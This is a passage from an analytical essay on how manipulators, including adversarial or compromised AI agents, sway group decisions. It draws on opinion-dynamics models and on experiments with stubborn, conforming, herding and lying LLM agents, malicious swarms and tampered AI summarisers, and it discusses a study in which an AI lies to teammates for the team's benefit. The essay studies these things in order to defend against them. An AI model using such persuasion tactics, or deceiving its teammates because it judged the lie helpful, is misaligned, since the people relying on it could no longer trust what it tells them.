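The honest members reach 0.1 after one round, pass 0.5 in the seventh and reach about 0.65 after ten. They approach 1 because every round closes a tenth of the remaining gap and nothing pulls them back. A hundred honest members would move as fast as three, provided each still gave the manipulator a tenth of their attention.

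The manipulator can sway people it never contacts. Suppose an officer gives the manipulator's opinion a weight of 0.1 and splits the remaining weight equally between her own opinion and a colleague's. The colleague hears only her and weighs her opinion equally with his own. If both start at 0 and the manipulator stays at 1, then after ten rounds she is at 0.43 and he is at 0.37.

Removing the manipulator doesn't undo the damage. If the manipulator leaves the first group after ten rounds, the honest members stay at 0.65 because they all agree, so averaging changes nothing.

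A second stubborn member can limit the damage. If an honest member holds 0 just as firmly and also gets a weight of 0.1, the others settle at 0.5. When stubborn members influence everyone else, their opinions alone determine where the group ends up, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017).

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, an extension of DeGroot's, assumes that everyone stays partly attached to their first opinion. If that first opinion makes up 10% of each updated opinion in the example, the honest members settle at about 0.47, and they drift back to 0 once the manipulator leaves. But members who are honestly mistaken also stay attached to their first opinions, and the group finds it harder to agree.

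### Where the manipulator sits

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents behave this way. They ran groups of six agents on each of six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each group discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. The agents argued in ordinary language and reported how likely they thought each answer was. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fit these reports well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 to 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

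The attacker's influence depended heavily on its position. The team counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents eventually got right without an attacker. This happened 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, where the other agents heard only from it. The rate was 33% when everyone heard everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star.

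Abedini and colleagues also derive formulas for the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion. The table applies them to groups in which each honest member's final opinion is half their first opinion and half the average of the opinions they hear.

| Attacker's position | Share in a group of 6 | Share in a group of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 58% | 51% |
| Everyone hears everyone | 31% | 3% |
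| Edge of a star | 23% | 2% |

Adding honest members dilutes an attacker in the other two positions, but barely affects one at the centre.

An older experiment seems to show the opposite. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into teams of two to five that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work down a chain, by 10.5% in teams of equals, and by only 5.5% in teams where a higher-level agent compared the others' answers. But the faulty agent was never the one at the top. The two experiments suggest that a central agent protects the group when it is honest but does the most harm when an attacker controls it.

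The task also made a difference. Programming suffered most from the faulty agent, with a drop of 22.6%, and translation least, with 4.7%.

Researchers disagree about how well averaging describes AI agents. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot's model closely and groups of Mistral Large agents did not. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that averaging can never take a group outside the range of its first opinions, so the model cannot describe a discussion that leaves that range. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that the connections between agents predicted little about the group's final opinions. That study used small models, and Abedini and colleagues used larger ones with an attacker who never gave way, so both results may be right. The averaging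 model is probably a better guide to who has influence than to exact opinions.

### One adversary in a debate

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of a stubborn adversary in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. Three agents debated questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law for three rounds, then took a majority vote. When one agent argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%, depending on the model and the subject.

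Part of this fall required no persuasion, because the adversary held one of the three votes. The change between the first vote and the last is a better measure of the adversary's influence. GPT-3.5 groups lost 20 to 30 percentage points during the debate, while GPT-4o groups ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds didn't help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Warning the agents about a possible adversary helped some models but not all.

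These models are now old, but Abedini and colleagues' results show that the problem persists in models released in 2025 and 2026, despite GPT-4o's resistance. However, the two teams used different questions and measures.

An attacker who only wants to prevent a decision may have an easier task. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents had to settle on a number and had no preference about which one, yet a single disruptive agent made agreement collapse. The study used two small models, and larger groups had trouble agreeing even without an attacker.

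### Following the majority

The adversary in these debates had to argue its case, but a manipulator who controls several members of a group can rely on conformity, the tendency to adopt an answer because others have given it.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, showed models from 2024 the answers of six other agents before asking for their own. When all six gave the same wrong answer, five leading models gave wrong answers to an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The figure rose to 31.3% if the six had been right in earlier rounds, so a group, like a single adviser, can mislead more effectively after building a good record.

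The reverse also worked. When six agents that had been wrong in earlier rounds gave the right answer, the models abandoned that answer 47.2% of the time, even though they had chosen it when answering alone. An attacker might therefore discredit a right answer by having unreliable agents endorse it.

Weng and colleagues' percentages probably include some switches that would have happened without any pressure from other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider questions on which they disagreed, without seeing one another's answers. The agents still changed 37% of their answers. Once they could see what the others thought, they switched 29.3% of the unchanged answers to another agent's answer, and some of those switches were corrections.

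*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models against seven agents that all gave the same wrong answer, and varied the labels on the agents. It used a stricter measure that counts only switches to that wrong answer.

| The seven who are wrong | How often the model adopts their answer |
|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% |
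| Different group | 7.6% |
| Different group, plus one correct ally from the model's own group | 5.2% |
| Same group, plus one correct ally from a different group | 21.4% |

The figures for labelled groups are averages over three kinds of label: AI or human, model family, and a meaningless division into blue and green. Models adopted wrong answers from the other group least often when the labels were colours, at only 4.2% of the time. An attacker who can fake a label can therefore gain influence without improving the argument.

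The last row is the most worrying for mixed committees, because a correct outsider made the models conform more to their own group. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people in the 1950s, by contrast, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models' increase was smallest when the labels were "AI" and "human", so a human dissenter might do less harm than the average suggests. Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity rate without group labels to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effects.

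*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants often swayed a model no more than five did. All the models tested conformed, mostly towards answers close to their own and hardly at all towards distant ones. A manipulator may therefore get further by shifting a model's answer in small steps than by making one large false claim.

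### Claims that outlast the liar

A group can also come to treat a false claim as established fact. Suppose the compromised agent falsely reports that the applicant's main customer has renewed its contract. A second agent copies this into the loan file, and a third cites the file. By the time the bank discovers and removes the first agent, two uncompromised agents have repeated the claim.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups in which each agent held part of the evidence. Honest agents could recover the facts by sharing what they had, but a single liar who held a key piece did substantial damage. The honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the liar had left. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence reduced agreement on the wrong answer but left the group uncertain. Doubt from new members can apparently weaken a false consensus, but the group still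 needs someone with relevant evidence to correct it.

The claim may also come back from outside the group. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which fabricators spread claims through messages and articles on a simulated web. Honest agents may accept these claims, remember them and republish them, which creates new evidence for other agents to find. The paper compares this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

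These loops get around the common precaution of asking for a second source. An officer who asks for one will find it, but may not realise that both sources depend on the same lie.

### One owner, many voices

Jonathan Lebed had to type his stock tips under each invented name himself. AI agents could do this for thousands of names and keep each one's story consistent. In DeGroot's model, suppose the honest members start with an opinion of 0 and the manipulator holds at 1. A manipulator with five accounts, each given a weight of 0.1, moves the honest members to 0.5 after one round and 0.97 after five. With one account, the manipulator would move them only to 0.41 after five rounds.

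*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) forecasts that this will happen on a large scale. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

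The article's evidence comes mostly from less advanced operations. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers would collect the text for training. In 2016, human operators at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Twitter campaign, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

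The remaining claims by Schroeder and colleagues are projections. They expect that one party could run thousands of personas, place them in separate communities and make it look as if people who usually disagree had reached the same view. Real users might then repeat the message. The personas could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are run, and that growing public scepticism may reduce them.

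The forecast is more convincing about the cost of influence campaigns than about their effect. AI clearly makes it cheaper to write in many voices, and Schroeder and colleagues use the 2016 campaign to illustrate the limits of human operators. But that campaign also suggests that it is hard to reach people who don't already follow such accounts, and producing more text may not solve this.

Some newer evidence supports parts of the forecast. The agent that pressed an open-source maintainer in July 2026 invented several identities but failed to persuade him. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of that month's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents collaborated spontaneously and called themselves "the swarm". Those agents coordinated on a large scale, but the investigation does not show that a swarm can persuade the public.

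A small group may be at more risk than an electorate of millions because it takes fewer fake participants to form a majority. Five could be enough in the public comments on a planning application or a piece of code.

### When an AI system writes the summary

In some groups, an AI system summarises members' views or drafts a statement for them to approve. This puts it at the centre of the star network, even if it never offers an opinion.

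The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Each member writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft.
4. A simulated election uses these predictions to choose the winning draft.
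5. Members criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement in the same way.

DeepMind tested the system with 5,734 UK residents. Participants rated its statements as clearer and fairer than those of human mediators, and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The revised statements included criticisms from the minority. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI system's statements.

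A participant could try to shift the statement in their favor by exaggerating. The system uses what members write to predict what they will accept, so someone with a mild objection might get more concessions by claiming a strong one. A participant could also join under several names, each with a vote in the simulated election, or hide a prompt injection in a criticism.

Whoever controls the system has more options. If all 32 drafts lean the same way, the winner will too, even if the election is fair. The predictions are another weak point because, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the system infers people's support for each draft instead of asking them. The operator can also change the instructions, for example to emphasise disagreement instead of common ground.

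A small tilt in each summary can add up over many rounds. Suppose all the members start at 0.5 and the summary always reports their average plus 0.05. If they move halfway towards it each time, they will be at 0.75 after ten rounds, although no summary was more than 0.05 from what they thought. Unlike a stubborn member, a dishonest summariser doesn't have to defend a position that is visibly far from everyone else's. The drift would be small in a discussion with one revision, but it could be large for a committee that used the same assistant every week.

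DeepMind's system was designed to find common ground, so its results don't show how far a dishonest summariser could move a real group. They don't rule out the danger either, because summaries that successfully pushed people toward one side would also make their views converge. The closest comparison is the trivia teams with a lying assistant, but that assistant gave its own answers rather than summarising other people's.

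Even an honest summariser makes choices that affect the result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an objection by a critic, Volpe, that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. Using an AI mediator may also affect who takes part. In a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, respondents were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped run it, especially those sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, the summary will leave out their views even if no one tampers with it.

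### Don't larger groups correct errors?

Groups are often wiser than their members, though, and honest discussion can help AI agents. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models that exchanged feedback were more accurate than the same models alone in 19 of 21 settings. Huang and colleagues' teams also beat single agents by about five points when no agent was faulty.

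A large group reliably reaches the right decision by majority vote only if its members are right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Members who copy each other, rely on the same document or secretly have the same owner don't err independently, so a hundred of their votes may be little more reliable than one.

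Copies of one model may not be independent even before they start talking. They learned from the same data and probably share many blind spots, so a forged document that fools one is likely to fool the others. Discussion can then make the shared error worse. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that each distorted opinions in its own way as agents passed them on. In groups of easily swayed agents that all used one model, these distortions could build up into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents that held to their first opinions were affected much less.

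Discussion may also add little when the agents are copies of the same model. Hao and colleagues' five GPT-4o agents became more accurate individually when they could read each other's full reasoning. But their majority vote was no better than when each agent reconsidered alone, and the discussion used 57% more text.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of herding, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They repeated a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. In their version, 168,480 agents running on 13 models chose from 48 new songs, using only the titles and lyrics. Some agents chose independently. Others could see how many earlier agents in their group had recommended each song, and in half of these groups the most popular songs were listed first.

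When the agents could see the counts, their recommendations moved away from what independent agents preferred. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the list was in random order, and four times as large when it was sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted groups predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to independent preferences, but the AI groups showed no consistent correction.

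Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted. The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to real songs and chose which ones to download. The experiment also had no attacker and no right answer. But if the first 30 of a group's 720 agents can set the direction for the rest, an attacker who controls those 30 may not need to persuade anyone else.

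## Shared values as a defence

A manipulator wants a group to make a decision that the other members would reject if they knew the facts. One proposed defence is a shared value system, which is meant to ensure that no member seeks such a decision. It is a set of goals and norms that all members hold, or are built to follow, and know the others to hold. If the loan officer, her colleagues and the bank's AI agents all aim to make sound loans to honest borrowers, none of them gains by misleading another. A proposal to skip the income check for one applicant would also stand out, because no member should have a reason to make it.

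The proposal works best against a member whose goals differ from the group's, such as an adviser whose supplier has tuned it to increase lending. It is less effective against an outsider who lies to honest members.

### Three ways to share values

A developer can train the AI system toward the group's values, for example by rewarding recommendations that members approve of on reflection. Training can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but nobody can directly inspect which values the system has learned. The bank's adviser that learned to soften its warnings had been trained on whether officers accepted its advice, which was a poor measure of what the bank wanted.

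The group can instead write down common rules and check every proposal against them, whoever makes it. A rule such as "no loan without verified accounts" works even if the members know nothing about the adviser's aims. But rules cover only what their writers thought of, and an attacker who knows the rules can design a proposal that passes, as Libicki's fake loan applicants did.

An AI system can also treat people's goals as its own while remaining unsure what those goals are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In their game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to learn this from the person's actions.

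Uncertainty about people's goals gives such a machine a reason to ask about them. Suppose the adviser estimates a 70% chance that the bank wants to expand its lending and a 30% chance that it wants to cut its risks. Approving a borderline loan is worth 10 to the bank in the first case and −20 in the second, and refusing is worth nothing. Approving without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Asking first, and approving only if the bank wants to expand, is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. An adviser that was certain of the bank's goals would calculate no gain from asking.

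The weakness of this defence is that the machine learns goals from behaviour. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, point out that such learning depends on assumptions about what produced the behaviour. An attacker who can pose as the bank's head of credit could therefore teach the adviser the wrong goals, which it would then pursue as if they were the right ones.

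### How much a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can credibly communicate when its goals differ from the decision-maker's. In the standard example, the adviser knows a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message that costs nothing and nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. The decision-maker then chooses an answer $a$. Her loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and the adviser's is $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so the adviser wants an answer $b$ higher than she does. She knows $b$ but not $\theta$. At the bank, $\theta$ might be the right size for the baker's loan, as a fraction of the most the bank would lend.

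With $b=0$, the adviser can report the number exactly, because any lie would move the answer away from the one it wants too.

With $b=0.1$, she can't rely on exact reports. If she believed them, the adviser would report 0.6 when the number was 0.5. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so it would report 0.7, and so on. A coarse report can still be credible, because the adviser could then exaggerate only by a large step, which may push her decision past even what the adviser wants.

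Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at $x$. Her best answer is the middle of the range she has heard, which is $x/2$ after "low" and $(1+x)/2$ after "high". For the adviser to be truthful on both sides of the line, it must be indifferent exactly on it. Its preferred answer there, $x+b$, must lie halfway between her two answers:

$$x+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2}+\frac{1+x}{2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2}-2b.$$

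With $b=0.1$, the line falls at 0.3, and her answers are 0.15 and 0.65. If the number is 0.25, the adviser would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". With $b=0.25$, the line falls at 0, so the adviser would say "high" whatever the number was, and she learns nothing.

Reports can be finer only when the conflict $b$ is smaller. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, applies the same condition to every dividing line and finds that each interval must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. $N$ intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if $2bN(N-1)$ is less than 1. Three intervals therefore require $b$ below 1/12, so $b=0.1$ allows at most two. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected errors in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

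The average losses show what the conflict costs both sides.

| Conflict $b$ | Most informative report | Decision-maker's loss | Adviser's loss | Her loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | One of four intervals | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | Above or below 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

The adviser also loses from its own bias. At $b=0.1$ it would lose only 0.010 if it could commit to reporting exactly, so even a supplier with slightly different interests can gain from an adviser that cannot exaggerate. The last column shows that when the conflict is small and she knows its size, she does better to let the adviser decide than to rely on the vague reports that her suspicion produces.

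Small conflicts may also do no harm if the facts can take only a few separate values. If the number can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, an adviser with a bias below 1/8 will report it exactly, because the next value up would exceed the adviser's preferred number by more than the true value falls short of it. In Wolitzky's example the bias is 3/16, and exact reporting fails.

In the model, identical goals make honest communication possible but do not guarantee it. *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser's messages mean nothing, the decision-maker ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Members therefore need to know that they share goals and to expect others to listen.

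The other limit is that attackers usually want the same decision whatever the facts. A fraudster wants the loan whether or not he can repay it. A decision-maker who knew this would learn nothing from what he said and could not be fooled by it. Cognitive hacking gets around this protection by misleading her about $b$.

### Do AI advisers behave like this?

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role and collected 39,569 messages. The models received the number, their bias and the game's scoring rule. They reported the number exactly when they had no bias, and mostly reported the number plus the bias when they had one. At a bias of $b=0.01$, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

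This strategy reveals nearly everything to someone who knows about it, because she can subtract the bias. On a scale where 1 means full information, the messages averaged about 0.82 at $b=0.12$, excluding one model that too often broke the required format. The most informative equilibrium would score 0.18. It made hardly any difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the models to maximise their own payoff. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

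So a mild conflict of interest may harm communication less than Crawford and Sobel's result suggests. But the receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned how messages related to the true numbers. A loan officer who took the reports at face value would choose an answer too high by exactly the amount the adviser wanted.

The models were also open only when nobody asked them to be otherwise. When a hint gave the number of intervals in the best strategic report, the models that reason before answering named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. An owner who wants a strategically vague adviser could probably get one by asking a capable model to be vague.

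### FASCAI: values that set the procedure

*Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes using nudges to build values into joint decisions. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one outcome more likely without removing any option. The proposed design, FASCAI (Fast and Slow Collaborative AI), draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

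A controller sits between the person and the AI system and chooses how they work together on each case. The AI system may show its recommendation at once, which encourages the person to accept it quickly because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. It may wait until she has made an initial decision, so that she has to compare her decision with the recommendation. Or it may wait and then ask whether she wants to see its recommendation, along with its confidence and past record, which makes her consider how sure she is. The controller can also leave the decision entirely to the person or to the AI system. It bases this choice on the AI system's confidence and on which of them has done better on similar cases.

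| AI's confidence | AI has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Person decides, then sees the recommendation and may revise | Person decides alone |
| Medium | Person sees the recommendation at once, then decides | Person decides, then may ask for the recommendation |
| High | AI decides alone | Person decides, then sees the recommendation and may revise |

The group's values determine how to fill in this table. Ganapini and colleagues chose this version to support good decisions, people's control over them and people's learning. A group that cared more about speed could fill it in differently. The paper describes this version inconsistently. In one passage, only a highly confident AI system with the better record gives immediate recommendations, but in the table that system decides alone. The difference matters for security because it determines whether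 anyone looks at the case.

FASCAI was a proposal, and its paper reports no experiment. Ganapini and colleagues describe tests they plan to run and list seven open questions, including whether AI recommendations anchor people strongly enough, whether people accept such nudges, and whether the combination beats a person or an AI system working alone. They cite evidence that well-timed collaboration can improve decisions, but it comes from systems that don't use nudges.

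Asking people to decide before they see the assistant's answer seems a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough on its own. The trivia teams did this, and the lying assistant still lowered their scores.

FASCAI also gives attackers a new target, the adviser's confidence. Suppose the adviser has a better record than the loan officer, and a forged document raises its confidence in a bad loan from low to high. The case moves from the top of the table, where the officer forms her own view, to the bottom, where the adviser decides without her. A bank could prevent this by never letting the adviser decide alone, as Ganapini and colleagues suggest for risky decisions. Even then, the values determine only how a recommendation reaches the officer, and nothing in the design checks whether the recommendation serves those values.

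### Deception for the greater good

When a system shows its recommendation immediately, it exploits a known weakness in people's judgement. Ganapini and colleagues think nudges fall short of full manipulation, because people can refuse them. But exploiting that weakness is still mild manipulation, even when it serves goals the person shares.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that an AI system that has exactly the team's goals, and understands them, may still decide to lie. This can happen when it knows more than its human teammate, or reasons faster, and calculates that a false statement will help the team.

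The study's 147 participants, recruited online, were asked to imagine searching a building after an earthquake with one teammate. In one scenario, a searcher falsely reports that an area is clear so that the teammate will go where he is more useful. In another, the searcher explains a roundabout route by saying that a door is blocked, which is false but quicker than listing all the real obstacles. In the third, the searcher deceives without words, blocking the teammate's path so that the teammate has to take a longer route and open a locked door that the searcher needs. Depending on the group, the searcher and the teammate were both human, or one of them was a robot.

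People were divided over the false report, and it made little difference who was deceiving whom. They were more willing to accept the false explanation than the report, and about 60% approved of it when the listener was a robot. Approval largely disappeared if the teammate was going to find out, unless the teammate was a robot. People were responding to an imagined emergency, so their answers show what they find acceptable in principle, not how they would treat an AI system that had lied to them.

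The rescue cases don't contradict Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an adviser can send any message without using time or resources, and the listener draws the right conclusion from it. In the damaged building, telling the truth takes up scarce radio time, and the listener may not work out what it implies. Shared goals remove the motive for selfish lies, but an adviser can still have a reason to lie if it saves time.

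The best way to rule out lies meant to help the group is to make honesty one of the shared values. This might slow the search for the best option, but it is probably worthwhile in most joint decisions, because a lie helps only if the liar is right about what is best. If someone has misled the AI system, a teammate who hears the truth about its plan might catch the mistake. A group that tolerates helpful lies also can't treat a false statement from the AI system as a sign that something is wrong.

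Placebos in medicine are a partial comparison. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that a placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and that this trust is likely to erode once patients know that doctors deceive them. They also describe a better option for hurried teams, in which the searcher could give the short, true explanation that two parts of the building don't connect on the upper side of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to this, although the searcher had not used that fact to plan the route.

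### Similar values and misplaced trust

People and AI agents may trust others more when they seem to share their values. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), simulated agents with more similar values tended to rate each other as more trustworthy. A pair of agents that both valued universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, was among those that gave the highest trust score.

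*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a more complicated pattern in simulated missions. Trust in a robot rose when its values roughly matched the person's. When their values differed, trust fell if the danger was high but stayed high if the danger was low. When both were extremely averse to risk, trust was low despite their matching values, because the robot seemed overcautious. Both sets of results come from simulations, so they are weak evidence of how strongly real people respond.

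The obvious attack on this defence is to claim to share the decision-maker's values. That claim is itself cheap talk, since an adviser with a large bias has every reason to make it too. Soffer and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a meaningless group label can increase an agent's influence.

A decision-maker who wrongly believes that an adviser shares her values can do worse than if she had no adviser. In Crawford and Sobel's example, suppose the adviser's true bias is 0.5, but the decision-maker believes it is zero and accepts every report. The adviser reports the number plus 0.5, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The decision-maker's average loss is then 1/6, twice the 1/12 she would lose by ignoring the adviser and always answering 0.5.

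Similarity can still be a reason for trust, because an adviser that really shares a decision-maker's goals deserves more of it, but she needs evidence that is hard to fake. She can learn most from cases where the group's goals and a suspected hidden goal would lead to different recommendations. If an adviser comes from a firm that earns a fee on every loan, she can learn more about its goals when it recommends refusing a loan than when it recommends approving one. Disclosing the fee would help her identify those cases. A patient attacker could still recommend some refusals to build trust, but the firm would lose a fee each time.

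### Honest members with false evidence

Members who share values can still hold false beliefs. Suppose the right answer is 0.5, but forged accounts convince the adviser that it is 0.8. An adviser with no bias will report 0.8, and the officer will accept it because she is right to trust its intentions. If the adviser had a known bias of 0.1, it would say "high" and she would answer 0.65, with or without the forgery. Full trust is better on average, but it also passes on all of an attacker's error. Written rules have the same weakness, because a good forgery can satisfy a rule that requires verified accounts.

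Shared values can make mistakes easier to correct than in a group whose members protect their own interests. A member with no stake in the false claim has no reason to hide where it came from, or to defend it once someone shows that the accounts are forged. But someone still has to find evidence of the forgery, which shared goals don't provide.

### Whose values?

Most real decisions involve people whose values conflict, as Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out, and a company may design its products to maximise its own profit. At the bank, the sales manager wants more loans, the risk department wants fewer defaults, the baker wants her shop, and the adviser's supplier wants its contract renewed. "Shared values" could easily mean the values of whoever configured the system. An attacker who changed that configuration could influence every later decision, and none of the resulting proposals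 would look like violations.

The AI system may also change the values it is supposed to follow. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that people can absorb values from AI advisers without noticing. In one experiment they describe, people wrote about whether social media was good for society with help from a biased writing assistant. Afterwards, their opinions tended to lean the same way as the assistant's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors when they no longer had its help.

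These experiments measured opinions and errors after brief use, so lasting changes in values are still a conjecture. But if they happen, a committee's growing agreement with its adviser is poor evidence that the adviser learned the committee's values, because the committee may have adopted the adviser's values instead.

Shared values can help defend a group even if its members don't agree on everything. People who disagree about how much risk a bank should take can still agree that nobody may forge documents or hide whom they work for. Narrow rules like these would catch many attacks if someone enforced them. The members could also write down their goals before hearing from an adviser and compare them with their goals a year later. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding the right kinds of friction to people's choices to protect their values.

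Some disagreement also helps a defender. If the sales manager and the adviser both like a loan, the person from the risk department is the most likely to ask for the original accounts.

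## Transparency as a defence

Transparency means showing who or what is advising, on what evidence, by what reasoning and in whose interest. The colleague from the risk department, for example, can ask for the original accounts only if she knows that the adviser relied on them. Transparency is an obvious remedy for hidden influence, which some philosophers treat as the defining feature of manipulation. But disclosure only gives people a chance to react, so it doesn't help if they ignore it or don't know what to do about it.

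### Five things to disclose

At the bank, the adviser or its supplier could disclose five things about a recommendation. Each disclosure helps against different attacks and leaves the loan officer with different work to do.

| Disclosure | Attack it could expose | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is an AI system | A program posing as a colleague or a satisfied customer | Decide how much weight such a message deserves |
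| Where its evidence came from | A forged document, or several reports that repeat one claim | Trace each claim back and confirm the source |
| Its reasons | A rating that rests on a planted or irrelevant fact | Check the reasons against the file and ask what is missing |
| Its confidence and past accuracy | A poor adviser with an authoritative manner | Compare them with actual results on similar files |
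| Whose interest it serves | Advice slanted towards a supplier's fee | Correct for the slant or use another adviser |

Each kind of disclosure misses some manipulations. One compromised agent made the false claim that a customer had renewed its contract, and two honest agents repeated it. If the loan file recorded where each agent got the claim, an officer looking for a second source would see that she had only one. The record wouldn't reveal that the accountant had left out the departing customer, because every figure in his report had a sound origin. It would also fail if the attacker could write a false origin into the file, which is a problem of authentication.

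### Labels on AI-written messages

The simplest disclosure is a label identifying a message as AI-generated. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model and others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no author. Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

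The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that was also not statistically significant. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't simply missed it. Older readers were an exception, as the messages raised their support by about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

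Other experiments have found a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. In another, people who learned that an AI system had written some advice thought its source less competent, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. These results may be compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured changes in opinion. They cite earlier evidence that people's ratings of a political message don't always match its effect on them.

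She may not be making a mistake. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and AI authorship doesn't make a sound argument weaker. Their label also called the AI model an expert, which a legally required label would not do. A better test of labels as a defence would be to label both misleading and accurate messages and measure whether readers reject more of the misleading ones.

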